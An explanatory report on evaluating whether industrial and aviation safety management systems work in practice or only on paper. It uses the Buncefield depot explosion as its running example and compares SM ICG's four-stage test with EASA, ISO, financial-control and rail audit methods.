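# Evaluating whether a safety management system works in practice or only on paper

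## What a safety management system is and how it can exist only on paper

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes by which an organisation identifies hazards, controls risks, checks the controls and improves them. In much of the world, airlines, chemical plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and nuclear sites must run one. Regulators and auditors have to judge whether the system works, which is difficult because an organisation can document an SMS in full while its staff work much as they would without it.

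The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a documented SMS on 11 December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a storage tank and exploded. The tank's level gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Over 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour ignited. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire involved over 20 tanks and lasted five days. Independent auditors had examined the site before the accident, but they checked whether a system was in place, not whether people used it or whether it was effective, according to *Buncefield*, published after the criminal trials by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator of major accident hazards. Fines and costs for the five convicted companies totalled almost £10 million, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Buncefield response*.

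### The four components, and one hazard followed through them

Aviation has the clearest general description of a safety management system (SMS). *Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2016), a standard from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines an SMS as a systematic approach to managing safety, including the necessary structures, accountability, responsibilities, policies and procedures. An organisation can write down every item on that list, which helps a regulator but also makes it possible for the system to exist only on paper.

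The standard divides an SMS into four components, with twelve elements among them:

- **Safety policy and objectives**: management's commitment, who answers for safety, the appointment of a safety manager, emergency planning and the SMS documents.
- **Safety risk management**: identifying hazards, then assessing and controlling the risks they pose.
- **Safety assurance**: measuring safety performance, checking that the risk controls work, managing change and improving the SMS.
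- **Safety promotion**: training and communication.

According to ICAO's online guidance, all twelve elements apply to every provider, whatever its size. A small flying school can meet them with a much simpler system than an airline's.

Annex 19 does not apply to fuel depots, but its components are general enough to fit one. The hazard at Buncefield, for example, was a level gauge that could stick while a tank was filling. The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the night of the explosion.

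Policy has to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. A senior manager has to be accountable for the safety of the tanks, and staff have to know which managers may decide that a risk is tolerable, so that a supervisor who sees a frozen reading knows who can take the tank out of service. The company that legally operated the Buncefield site had no employees and a board that met twice a year. The staff worked for Total, one of the company's two owners. Total's head office was supposed to provide engineering support but mostly did not.

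Risk management begins when a supervisor reports the first failure. Someone then asks how likely the gauge is to stick again and what would happen if nobody could see the level rising. The result would be a large petrol spill, so the depot needs a risk control, meaning a device, rule or action that prevents or limits harm. The depot could replace the gauge or stop filling that tank until it had found the fault, and it would certainly need to check that the independent switch worked. In practice, supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its top position and letting it settle again. At other times they called in the maintenance contractor, whose staff never found out why it kept sticking.

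An organisation uses assurance to find out when its repair has not held. The depot had an electronic defect log for this purpose, but the 14 failures were not on it, and the Operations Manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Assurance also covers management of change, which means assessing the risks of a change before making it. The depot had replaced the independent switch in July 2004 without assessing the risks.

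That omission continued into promotion. The new switch worked only if a padlock held its test lever level. Anyone testing the switch needed to know this, but nobody on the site did.

The components depend on one another. An empty defect log gives a risk assessor nothing to assess, and a manager with full authority to close a tank will not close it if nobody has told him the gauge is failing.

### Why regulators came to require systems

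Older safety law mostly set specific requirements, such as the thickness of a pressure vessel, the number of lifeboats or the licence a pilot must hold. Inspectors can check such rules quickly, and ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) credits the traditional compliance-based approach with aviation's existing safety record and keeps it as the foundation for newer methods. But regulators can write such rules only for hazards they already understand, and each rule has to cover sites that differ.

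Several of the accidents that pushed regulators further had at least as much to do with how people ran the plant as with its equipment. In 1974, a chemical works at Flixborough, England, exploded and killed 28 people after staff had installed a makeshift bypass pipe without a proper engineering check. It is hard to imagine a list of approved equipment catching this, but a working management-of-change process might well have. The second Seveso Directive, a European law of 1996, required the most hazardous chemical sites to have an SMS and to describe it in a safety report to the regulator. Buncefield came under the British version of that law.

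Offshore oil followed a similar course after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988 and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that its installation was safe and its SMS adequate. In nuclear power, the 1986 Chernobyl accident drew international attention to management and attitudes to safety. British nuclear site licences leave much of the detail to the operator, who must both make adequate arrangements and implement them. Rail had an extra reason to require an SMS, because hazards crossed company boundaries once several companies ran trains on the same tracks. A 2004 European directive required one of both train operators and track managers. In 2013, aviation gathered its own requirements, previously scattered over several annexes, into Annex 19.

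The change made inspectors' jobs harder. An inspector can mostly check compliance with a lifeboat rule by looking at the lifeboats, but when a rule requires a process, seeing the manual establishes little because the manual only describes the process. For aviation, ICAO concludes that if industry develops its own means of reaching a safety outcome, States have to evaluate each provider's approach.

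The 2016 edition of Annex 19 only recommended that States periodically review each provider's safety performance. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), applicable from 26 November 2026, requires States, as a binding standard, to have mechanisms for periodically assessing each provider's SMS. It also adds the word "resources" to the title of the policy component.

### Four ways of existing only on paper

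**The organisation never put the system into use.** Total's head office had given the Buncefield site a Loss Control Manual. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that the accident might well not have happened if the site had implemented the systems in it. The manual required the site to keep a list of safety-critical parts. Staff produced one with little guidance and no clear rationale, and it was too inaccurate to use for maintenance. The control-room screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know that.

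**Staff use the system only where inspectors look.** A plant might keep faultless work permits on the day shift, when auditors visit, and let the night shift improvise. Direct evidence of this is hard to find because it happens out of auditors' sight. Allford's *The process safety audit*, a review of auditing among European chemical and energy companies, reports that several commentators complain that SMS audits have become rituals staged by companies. It also cites a 2004 guide by A. S. Bunker whose subtitle promises to teach companies how to take control of an audit away from the auditors. The guide's existence suggests demand for the tactic but doesn't show how many sites use it.

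**Staff use the system, but it does not fit the hazard.** The SMS at Buncefield concentrated on personal safety, the prevention of ordinary injuries to workers, and covered keeping petrol inside tanks in little depth. Total evaluated its contractors' personal protection on site, but not whether they were technically competent to maintain the equipment meant to prevent an overflow. The shift handover form also fit the hazard poorly, with space for information about only one of the three pipelines that fed the depot.

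This case is difficult to evaluate because the records can be complete and the staff diligent. Allford concludes that, in company audits, operators are more willing to check whether they do what they say they do than whether they do what they should. Stricter compliance would not have helped with the handover form.

**The organisation once used the system and has let it lapse.** The sociologist Scott Snook called this process practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Local practice slowly moves away from written procedure, and each step seems reasonable to the people who take it. A lapsed system is easy to mistake for a working one because it leaves behind genuine records, trained staff and perhaps a good result from an earlier evaluation. SM ICG, a group of national aviation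 authorities, therefore wants regulators to repeat their evaluations regularly. Its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), which evaluators use to judge each item as present, suitable, operating or effective, lists checking that processes remain in operation as one purpose of re-evaluation.

A site can be in several of these conditions at once, as Buncefield was. Distinguishing them still matters because they need different remedies. Training and supervision may get people to follow a lapsed procedure again, but they will not fix one that was wrong for the hazard from the start.

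### Decoupling, and the difference between work as described and work as done

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the name "decoupling" to a gap between an organisation's formal structure and what its members do. Organisations adopt many formal plans, departments and procedures that seem to have little to do with their daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that they do so because outsiders expect it. A school or hospital with the expected structure looks legitimate, which helps it get money, staff and permission to operate whether or not the structure improves the teaching or the medicine. The structure often conflicts with what the daily work requires, and many organisations cope by letting the two run separately.

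A safety management system can easily exist only on paper, because the law requires one, an outside body has to accept it, and the reward for having it, such as a licence, arrives long before anyone can see whether it prevents accidents. The Buncefield safety report, which a contractor wrote and the board never scrutinised, is a good example. The COMAH Competent Authority remarked that if the directors had taken more interest, they would have seen that parts of the report were "aspirational" and did not truly reflect conditions on the site.

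Meyer and Rowan also predicted that decoupled organisations would avoid real inspection or turn it into ceremony, because a close look at the work would expose the gap. If they were right, the organisations with the widest gap will tend to have the least thorough audits.

Safety researchers describe a similar gap in individual tasks between work as described, which is the job as it appears in procedures and in what managers tell visitors, and work as done, which is what happens on the shift. Much of the literature calls the first "work as imagined". Some difference is normal and even useful, because no procedure covers every situation and people have to adapt. An evaluator who counted every departure from the manual as a failure would condemn most workplaces, including good ones.

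Tank filling at Buncefield shows why departures from written procedures can be hard to judge. The procedures gave no guidance on which tank to fill, or on when, if ever, a supervisor could deliberately fill one past its high-level alarm. Each of the eight supervisors used the alarms in his own way, and when storage was short they sometimes let the level rise past the high alarm and occasionally past the one above it. They also brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full. The clock was a sensible improvisation, but no manager recognized it as a sign that the supervisors no longer trusted the official instruments they depended on.

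A safety management system can exist only on paper without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations run largely on good faith. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and, out of courtesy, do not check. The judge who sentenced the Buncefield companies spoke of "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety", and noted that the prosecution had not made cost cutting itself a major feature of its case.

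The details fit that description. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and, with overtime, sometimes 84 hours in a week. They resisted the hiring of another supervisor because they would have lost income. They tried to spend 15 minutes on each handover, knowing they were not paid for that time. The Terminal Co-ordinator had too much to do and got little help implementing the SMS. The courts punished the companies for their failings, but an investigator looking for a plan to deceive the regulator would have missed nearly all of the failings described here.

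An evaluator who relies on asking people can be misled even when they answer honestly, because they can sincerely describe a control that does not exist. The contractor's staff seem to have believed that the padlock on the switch was there to stop tampering, so they left it off. The switch was tested periodically, but after each test its lever was left unsecured, either already in the position that disabled the switch or free to drop into it.

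## The four-stage test used by aviation regulators

Aviation regulators have developed a test with four questions about each part of an SMS: has the organisation documented it, does it suit the organisation, do people use it, and does it make anything safer? An inspector who asks only one yes-or-no question about a control can get a true but useless answer. For example, the independent switch at Buncefield existed and was tested periodically, but it did not stop the flow of petrol.

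### Who wrote the test and how it works

The test comes from the Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG). When the group published version 2 of its evaluation tool in April 2019, its core members were 18 aviation authorities, including those of the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. ICAO took part as an observer. Regulators wrote the tool mainly for their own inspectors, but SM ICG also offers it to companies that want to evaluate themselves or their suppliers. A shared method also saves work, since an authority that trusts another country's evaluation of a repair station does not have to repeat it.

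The tool has more than 40 evaluation items, each a short statement about the SMS for the inspector to rate. The items follow the four components of Annex 19, but SM ICG put risk management first because it thought that component deserved the most attention. It also added a section on interfaces, the points where one organisation's safety depends on another's work.

An item is *present* if there is evidence that the organisation has included it in its SMS documentation. It is *suitable* if it fits the organisation's size, nature and complexity and the risk inherent in its activity. It is *operating* if there is evidence that it is in use and producing an output, and *effective* if there is evidence that it achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety. An inspector can judge presence, and much of suitability, in a desk review. To rate an item as operating, the inspector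 usually has to look at records and talk to staff as well.

The stages are only partly sequential. SM ICG requires an item to be present before it can be operating or effective, but has no matching rule for suitability. The shift handover form at Buncefield, which had space for only one of the three pipelines, would have been present and operating every day without being suitable.

Inspectors judge the four stages over time. Before approving a new airline, an authority checks that every process is present and suitable. It can do much of this by reading documents, although SM ICG points out that an inspector who visits can also give advice. It would make little sense to check the later stages yet, because a company that has not flown has no incident reports to show. Once operations begin, the authority should give the SMS time to mature before checking whether its processes are operating,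 though SM ICG does not say how long this should take. Under EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), an adaptation for the European Union, every process should be operating within the first oversight planning cycle, the period over which an authority schedules its inspections of an organisation. Neither SM ICG nor EASA sets a deadline for processes to become effective.

### One reporting system at all four stages

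Three of the items concern confidential reporting, which matters because many errors go unnoticed unless the person who made them reports them. Suppose an airline mechanic realises, after an aircraft has left, that he tightened its wheel nuts with a wrench overdue for calibration. Nobody saw him and the flight landed safely, so the airline will learn about the wrench only if he reports it.

The three items describe a reporting system that is simple to use and accessible to all staff, that gives feedback to the person who filed the report, and that staff say they trust. SM ICG describes each stage for the items together.

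An inspector can rate the system as **present** only if documents describe it. The documents must cover both mandatory and voluntary reports, provide for feedback and a database, and specify how the airline acts on reports and how quickly. A manual that invites staff to report but sets no deadlines for acting on reports would fall short. So would an unwritten arrangement in which mechanics phone the safety manager, however well it works.

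For a rating of **suitable**, the system must be easy for everyone to reach and use. The airline must also clearly define who gives feedback, when and in what form, and must protect reporters' data and identities. If the only reporting form is on a head-office network that mechanics at the second base cannot log into, the system is present but not suitable. Confidentiality can also fail when a team is small. If three mechanics work the night shift, removing the name from a report about that shift will not hide who wrote it.

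An inspector judges whether the system is **operating** from the database and the staff rather than the manual. Personnel must know their responsibilities and be using the system. The airline must evaluate, analyse and store reports within its own deadlines, and tell reporters what action it has taken or why it has taken none. An empty database or a backlog of overdue reports would prevent the rating. SM ICG's description requires that "all personnel" use the system. Taken literally, this would fail almost every airline, since many employees have nothing to report in a given year. A sensible inspector would instead look for whole groups that never report, such as the mechanics at an airline whose pilots file hundreds of reports.

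An **effective** system has a healthy volume and quality of reports. The airline acts on them promptly and uses them to make better decisions, staff express trust in the policy, and partners, suppliers and contractors can report too. Elsewhere in the tool, SM ICG suggests looking for reports of the reporter's own errors, including events nobody else saw. The mechanic's wrench is one such event. If every report is about somebody else's department, the inspector has reason to doubt that staff trust the system. Six reports of the same hazard with no change in between would also count against the system.

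The operating stage is therefore easier to meet than it first appears. The airline could log the mechanic's report, analyse it and tell him within the deadline that it would do nothing about the wrench. Its reporting system would still meet the operating stage, because acting on reports is required only at the effective stage.

The item about trust also fits the stages badly. An airline can document a policy that deserves trust but not trust itself, so it is hard to say what "present" would mean for this item. SM ICG's shared descriptions avoid this problem by mentioning trust only under "effective", so in practice the item has one stage.

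### Later changes and adaptations

Version 2 still seems to be current. *SM ICG SMS Evaluation Tool* (2024), a catalogue entry in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, lists no successor. But version 2 relies on the 2016 edition of Annex 19, so it predates Amendment 2. The amendment extends the SMS requirement to certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft certified for international flights, and the organisations that maintain those aircraft. It also revises the provisions on managing risk and safety performance, according to ICAO, and recommends that States be free to require an SMS of other organisations, such as ground handling companies. These changes do not affect the four stages, but authorities will need to check the wording of individual items against the new text.

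SM ICG encourages authorities to customise the tool. Thailand's regulator has republished it, and the UK CAA lists *CAA SMS Evaluation Tool V7* (2023) as its current version. EASA has adapted it further, adding sections on monitoring compliance with European rules and on the EU's occurrence-reporting law. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) described each item at every stage except "suitable", on the grounds that suitability is specific to each organisation and cannot be defined for all of them. EASA's 2023 edition adds the missing descriptions but still leaves the organisation to demonstrate that its system is suitable.

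Small changes in these descriptions can move a flaw from one stage to another. *Status update on SMS implementation* (Bosso, Grama and Boersma, 2024) presents the form that EASA's inspectors use for companies that design aircraft and their parts. A reporting system that contractors cannot use falls short of "effective" in SM ICG's version of the test, but short of "suitable" on EASA's form. Inspectors using the form also judge the health of a reporting system by how relevant its reports are, not how many there are. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every fact about a reporting system and still rate it differently because they were using different versions of the test.

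### What each rating leads to

The consequence of a flaw depends on the stage at which it falls. Under SM ICG's rules, an authority should refuse approval unless all processes are present and suitable. After approval, and once any transition period has ended, a process that is not operating results in a finding, a formal failure that the organisation must correct. If a process is operating but not effective, the inspector should not issue a finding but may make an observation, which only suggests an improvement.

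In the case of the mechanic's wrench, this means that the inspector could not issue a finding against the reporting system if the airline processed his report properly and then ignored the hazard. The inspector might be able to raise the problem under a different item, because SM ICG rates risk controls as "operating" only if the organisation is applying appropriate controls to reduce risks to an acceptable level. But the organisation defines the acceptable level, so it would have some room to argue.

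There are decent reasons for the restraint. An inspector can show that nobody has used a reporting system since March, but two competent inspectors might disagree about whether staff trust it enough. SM ICG acknowledges that some of the judgements may be subjective. The law is also a constraint. The web page for EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* describes the tool as not legally binding, and the EASA guidance says that inspectors can issue findings only against rules, while observations can go beyond them. A company with a poor rating has therefore not necessarily broken any rule. Design companies raised both issues in questions that EASA collected before a 2025 compliance deadline. One asked why inspectors were demanding maturity assessments that appeared in neither the regulation nor its guidance, and another asked how to avoid subjective evaluation in an audit.

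Because of the restraint, an established organisation can keep its approval indefinitely with processes that produce little besides records. An authority using the test can penalise an SMS that exists only on paper, but it has much less power over one whose processes people follow without any gain in safety.

SM ICG used to expect more of an SMS. The first version of its *Safety Management System Evaluation Tool* (2012) recommended that, under ongoing surveillance, every item should be at least operating and every element of the SMS should achieve effectiveness. It also envisaged a site visit during the initial assessment to check operation and effectiveness. Its definition of "effective" was looser, requiring only that an item be effective and achieve the desired outcome, whereas version 2 also requires a positive effect on safety. SM ICG still expects to find effective processes in a functioning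 SMS, but version 2 does not allow a finding when they are missing.

EASA has restored some of the pressure by allowing its inspectors to issue a finding for an ineffective process if the organisation has repeatedly and structurally ignored signs that its system is not effective, or has taken no action to improve it. The question then becomes what managers did when they learned that the process wasn't working, which is easier to establish from minutes and audit reports than whether the process works. Inspectors could issue a finding against an airline that received the same observation three times and did nothing.

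EASA also allows an authority to reward some organisations with a longer inspection cycle, but only if all their processes are operating and four of them are effective: hazard identification, risk assessment and mitigation, management of change, and compliance monitoring. The organisation must also have corrected earlier failures on time and have no findings of the most serious grade. Fewer inspections save an airline money, which gives it a reason to move beyond the operating stage without the authority having to prove a breach.

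### Enforcement against a deadline

European design companies show how severe consequences can affect the four stages. They and aircraft manufacturers were required to have an SMS from 7 March 2023, with two years to comply. According to EASA, manufacturers received a generic level 2 finding that day, the less serious of EASA's two grades. Design companies were to receive theirs during normal inspections. If a company had not closed its findings by 7 March 2025, the regulation required the authority to revoke, limit or suspend its certificate, in whole or in part.

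In June 2024, with less than nine months left, Bosso and colleagues reported that 14 of the 337 design organisations under EASA's oversight complied. There were 218 open level 2 findings, and EASA had yet to rate about a third of the organisations. Of those it had rated, 49 had every element of their SMS present, 15 had every element suitable, four had every element operating and one had every element effective. Low numbers are unsurprising halfway through a transition, but the drop from 49 to 15 suggests that many companies had written an SMS before working out how to fit it to their own business, since both ratings depend largely on documents.

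To comply, a company needed every element to be present and suitable, but only a minimum set to be operating. EASA set out that minimum in temporary guidance valid until the deadline. EASA defines an item as operating only when there is evidence of use and of an output, but some of the guidance was more lenient. The safety policy, for example, is operating only if the organisation reviews it periodically, yet EASA accepted a review that the company had scheduled but not yet held. For confidential reporting, EASA expected a system that staff knew about, a procedure, and trained people to process the reports, but it did not require evidence that anyone had submitted one.

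Some leniency was reasonable because new systems have little history. Taking away a design company's certificate would also be a drastic response to an unfinished safety review. The slide on certificate action included a call for "every effort to prevent the need" for it and a plan to send warning letters in the third quarter of 2024. Still, a severe penalty on a fixed date gives a regulator a motive to accept weaker evidence. An outsider who saw only that a company had closed its finding would not know how much of its SMS had ever been used.

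### If nobody wrote it down, it does not count

SM ICG's rule on documentation can produce odd results. Under the rule, an airline has no reporting system even if its mechanics have phoned the safety manager about every mistake for years and the safety manager has always acted on the calls.

SM ICG justifies the rule by saying that documentation ensures consistent, repeatable and systematic outcomes. "Ensures" is too strong, since the Loss Control Manual did little to ensure them at Buncefield, but there are sound reasons to write a practice down. An unwritten practice depends on the people who know it, so the phone calls may stop when the safety manager retires. An inspector also needs something to compare the practice with, and can't judge whether an airline deals with reports on time if it has never set a deadline. Finally, some knowledge is too important to leave to memory. At Buncefield,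 a written test procedure would have been the obvious place to explain what the padlock on the switch was for.

The requirement for a written procedure is hardest on small organisations. A flying school whose four instructors talk through each day's flying may identify hazards faster than an airline that records them in a database. The school still has to write a procedure to get its approval, and the quickest way to do that is to copy another organisation's. The authority then receives a document that does not describe how the school works, which is the kind of problem the later stages of the test are meant to detect. EASA similarly warns that inspectors who verify every element word by word may push an organisation into an inappropriate or overly complicated system.

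Other fields are more flexible. Many companies judge their financial controls against *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), published by COSO, a group of American accounting and finance bodies. COSO accepts that an unwritten policy can work where the practice is long-standing and well understood, particularly in a small organisation whose managers work closely with staff. It also warns that unwritten policies are easier to get round and become costly when staff leave.

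SM ICG's rule seems right as a condition for holding a certificate. Writing a page about the daily conversation would take the flying school very little effort, and the suitability stage allows the page to be short. But a rating of "not present" would be badly misleading as a description of how safe the school is. The evaluation form has a comments column for each item, where an inspector can record that the practice works while still asking for the page.

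### Suitability can lapse

A process that hasn't changed since its approval can still lose its rating of suitable, because the organisation may have changed around it. SM ICG therefore asks inspectors to reconsider suitability at later evaluations, taking into account any changes to the organisation and its activities. Suppose the regional airline opens a base in another country, but its reporting form exists only in English. Some of the mechanics may now find the form hard to use. Similarly, a new fleet of larger aircraft could make an old risk assessment obsolete.

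Organisations can fairly complain that this leaves them without a fixed standard. SM ICG lets the authority decide when a change is significant enough to warrant reviewing an existing evaluation, and it gives no threshold. A company planning a new base cannot be sure whether the move will lead to a review.

A more serious difficulty is that the authority may not find out about a change. A new base generates paperwork that the authority sees, but steady growth in traffic, the loss of experienced staff or a gradual shift of work to contractors may not. The authority then relies heavily on the organisation's own management of change, which is why EASA makes control over changes a condition of the longer inspection cycle. However, organisations that manage change poorly are also the least likely to report it. Regular re-evaluation helps because inspectors visit whether or not the organisation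 has reported a change.

SM ICG's rules also omit the consequences for a process that still operates but no longer suits the organisation. They cover a process that is unsuitable before approval and one that later stops operating. Since a process that no longer suits the organisation is presumably operating but not effective, a literal reader would conclude that the inspector may only make an observation. On that reading, the Buncefield handover form would have escaped a finding because staff used it on every shift. EASA's inspectors have better grounds for a finding, because its guidance allows one when the organisation has not properly addressed a serious risk. Without a similar provision, an authority that follows SM ICG's rules must reassess suitability but has no clear power to act on the result.

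### Staged tests outside aviation

Auditors in other fields also separate the design of a system from its use, though they divide the stages differently and sometimes use the same words for different things.

A company that wants its management system certified, for example its occupational safety system, hires a certification body. These bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), an international standard that splits the first audit in two. In stage 1, auditors review the documents, look at conditions on the site and decide whether the company is ready for the main audit. They also check whether it is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews, so they see a little of the system in use. Stage 2 takes place at the company's site, where auditors evaluate whether the company has implemented the system and whether the system is effective. ISO standards define effectiveness as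 the extent to which an organisation does what it planned and achieves the results it planned, so a company with undemanding plans could do well.

Auditors of financial controls distinguish design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control is effectively designed if it would prevent or detect errors when competent people operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if competent people with the necessary authority do operate it that way. SOC 2 reports, defined by the American accounting profession, apply the same distinction to companies that handle other people's data, such as cloud providers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often six to twelve months.

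Suppose a cloud provider has a rule that it will close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the rule would keep former staff out if people followed it. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also takes a sample of people who left during the period and checks when the provider closed their accounts. The auditor does not set out to measure whether break-ins became rarer, so "operating effectiveness" is closer to aviation's "operating" than to its "effective". A reader who moves between the two fields can easily confuse the terms. The financial version has the advantage of specifying a period, whereas SM ICG's definition of "operating" requires an output but not a sustained one.

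COSO uses the phrase "present and functioning". A component of a company's controls is present if it has been designed and implemented, and functioning if it remains part of how the company runs those controls. COSO's "present" therefore requires more than SM ICG's, which a document alone can satisfy. To call the whole system effective, COSO requires all five components to be present and functioning, and to operate together. SM ICG rates items one at a time and puts any overall judgement in a written summary.

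The Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, grades organisations on a single scale in its Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3). The 2019 edition has 26 criteria and five levels: ad hoc, managed, standardised, predictable and excellence. At the managed level, local teams get repeatable results, each in its own way. At the standardised level, the organisation has turned good practice into common processes, and at the predictable level it controls variation in them. RM3 gives some credit to good local practice before the organisation has standardised it, which SM ICG's documentation rule does not. But a process that nobody uses and one that everybody uses for the wrong hazard can get the same grade. SM ICG has moved slightly towards this kind of model by adding, in its sample summary, a level called "initiating" below the four stages and one called "excellence" above them.

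The table compares how far each test goes, using SM ICG's definitions of the four terms. "Inferred" means the auditor finds that a control is well designed and that people operate it, and concludes from this that it achieves its purpose, without necessarily measuring the result.

| Test | Present | Suitable | Operating | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM ICG, initial approval | Yes | Yes | No | No |
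| SM ICG, later surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no finding if missing |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, stage 1 | Yes | Partly | Signs of readiness only | No |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1, stage 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against planned results |
| Financial controls, design effectiveness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Financial controls, operating effectiveness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inferred |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
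| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, over a stated period | Inferred |
| COSO, present and functioning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inferred |
| RM3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the higher levels |

The tests differ in their consequences as well as their reach. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a failure that affects the system's capability to achieve its intended results is a major nonconformity, and the company must correct it before it can get its certificate. An auditor who finds a material weakness in the financial controls of a large American listed company must give an adverse opinion on those controls, even if the accounts are correct. An aviation inspector who follows SM ICG's rules and has equally good evidence that a process is not achieving its purpose can only suggest an improvement. The financial auditor has an easier task, however, because the controls have a narrow purpose and there are invoices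 and bank statements to check the accounts against. An aviation inspector has no comparable record of the accidents that a reporting system prevented.

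## Gathering evidence that procedures are followed

Evidence that a process is operating can come from several sources. *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (Hollinger, Baker and Morell, 2021) lists the least an evaluator should do: interview staff, examine processes, documents and records, and review the system's inputs and outputs. MITRE, the American non-profit that published the paper, offers such evaluations itself, but the list is hardly controversial. If anything, it is too short, because it does not explicitly include watching people work or testing the equipment, which cost more and are harder to fake.

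### Documents and records

A document, such as the written procedure for testing a tank's high-level switch, sets out what should happen. A record, such as the sheet a technician signed after last month's test, shows what somebody says happened.

Documents are the easiest evidence to gather, since an evaluator can read them at a desk before the visit. They can show that an organisation has assigned a responsibility or defined a process, and they sometimes reveal that a procedure doesn't fit the organisation, as when it refers to a job that no longer exists. However, an evaluator cannot tell from documents whether anyone follows the procedures, and some documents, like the Buncefield safety report, describe what the author hoped would happen.

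Records give more direct evidence of what was done. A good record of a valve test includes details that would be tedious to invent, such as the technician's name, the time of the test and the 11 seconds the valve took to close. A row of ticks is much weaker evidence. Records can be false, for example when a supervisor fills in a week of daily checks on Friday afternoon. An evaluator may notice that the readings never vary or that all the entries have the same time stamp. Missing records are harder to spot. At Buncefield, for example, some gauge failures were never entered in the defect log.

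Records take longer to review than documents, partly because the evaluator has to understand the work well enough to notice what is odd. The evaluator should choose which records to see, since a folder the company has prepared will probably contain its best ones. How many to examine is a statistical question.

### Interviews

In an interview, an evaluator can find out what a person knows and whether they can explain a control rather than recite it. But people may give rehearsed answers, or guarded ones if their manager is in the room. They may also be mistaken, as the contractor's staff at Buncefield were about the padlock.

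How much an evaluator learns depends heavily on how the questions are worded. The Forum for Nuclear Cooperation in Asia (FNCA) has a self-assessment form, intended mainly for research reactors, that asks whether changes important to safety were "made smoothly". A manager can answer yes without giving any details. An evaluator would learn more by asking a technician to describe the last time an alarm sounded, because the answer will contain a date, a place and other people's names, which the evaluator can check.

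Interviews take a lot of staff time. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, measured this in the early 1990s while trying out STATAS, an audit method for chemical sites. Hurst and Ratcliffe reported in *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique* that interviews took about 30 minutes for operators, up to an hour for middle managers and up to an hour and a half for senior managers. Longer interviews became unproductive. Two auditors took turns asking questions and taking notes, so a one-hour interview took at least three person-hours.

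### Watching the work and testing the equipment

An evaluator who watches a shift handover or a tank being filled can see things that nobody thought to mention. At Buncefield, for example, a visitor to the control room might have noticed the alarm clock and asked what it was for. But people take more care when somebody is watching, and the riskiest tasks, such as restarting a plant after a shutdown, may not happen during the visit. Observation is also slow, especially if the evaluator wants to see the night shift.

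A physical test can show whether a piece of equipment works on that day, regardless of its paperwork. At Buncefield, pressing the emergency stop button once would have shown that nobody had connected it.

Tests can mislead when they cover only part of a safety system. A technician who moves a switch's test lever may set off an alarm without learning whether the signal also reaches the valve. Testing can also cause a fault, as it did with the switch at Buncefield. A test that closes the main valve on a gas line stops the gas supply, so companies have a financial reason to test rarely or partially. One good result also doesn't establish much about management, because a new valve will close properly even at a site with no maintenance system.

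### KP3: testing equipment as well as systems

HSE combined physical tests with an evaluation of management in Key Programme 3 (KP3), an inspection programme covering oil and gas installations in British waters between 2004 and 2007. KP3 examined asset integrity, which HSE's *Key programme final reports* defines, roughly, as the ability of equipment to do its job without endangering people or the environment. According to Drilling Contractor's *3 year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*, operators cut offshore staff and maintenance when oil prices were low in the 1990s, and equipment deteriorated as a result. In 2002, two people died because of integrity failures.

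*Operators rebuked over safety procedures* (Offshore, 2007) puts the number of the installations at nearly 100, while *Managing Major Hazard Risk with Ageing Installations* (Blackmore, 2008) puts it at over 80.

HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes inspections by teams of three, including two technical specialists, usually from different disciplines. The teams worked through standard templates, some for use onshore and some for use on the installation itself. They scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, green for compliance, and white if they had not tested it or had no evidence. The white score is a small but valuable feature because on many audit forms a reader cannot distinguish a topic that passed from one that nobody looked at.

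The inspectors also gave traffic-light ratings to the condition of the plant and to tests of individual pieces of safety-critical equipment. These included emergency shutdown valves, which cut off the flow of oil or gas, and ventilation dampers, which can keep smoke out of the living quarters. A committee later reviewed the reports and gave each installation one overall traffic-light rating per topic.

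The physical state of the plant was "poor" at more than half of the sites, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). Inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, about 13 years of full-time work for one person. Blackmore concluded that one of the barriers against a major accident was degraded across the whole British offshore sector.

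The backlog could be measured in hours only because somebody had listed the jobs and estimated how long they would take, so the companies' maintenance systems were evidently producing an output. An auditor who checked only that planners logged and prioritised defects could have rated such a system as operating while the platform rusted. Occupational Health & Safety's *Three-Year Probe of UK Offshore Industry Finds Problems* (2007) adds that many senior managers were not making adequate use of the integrity data.

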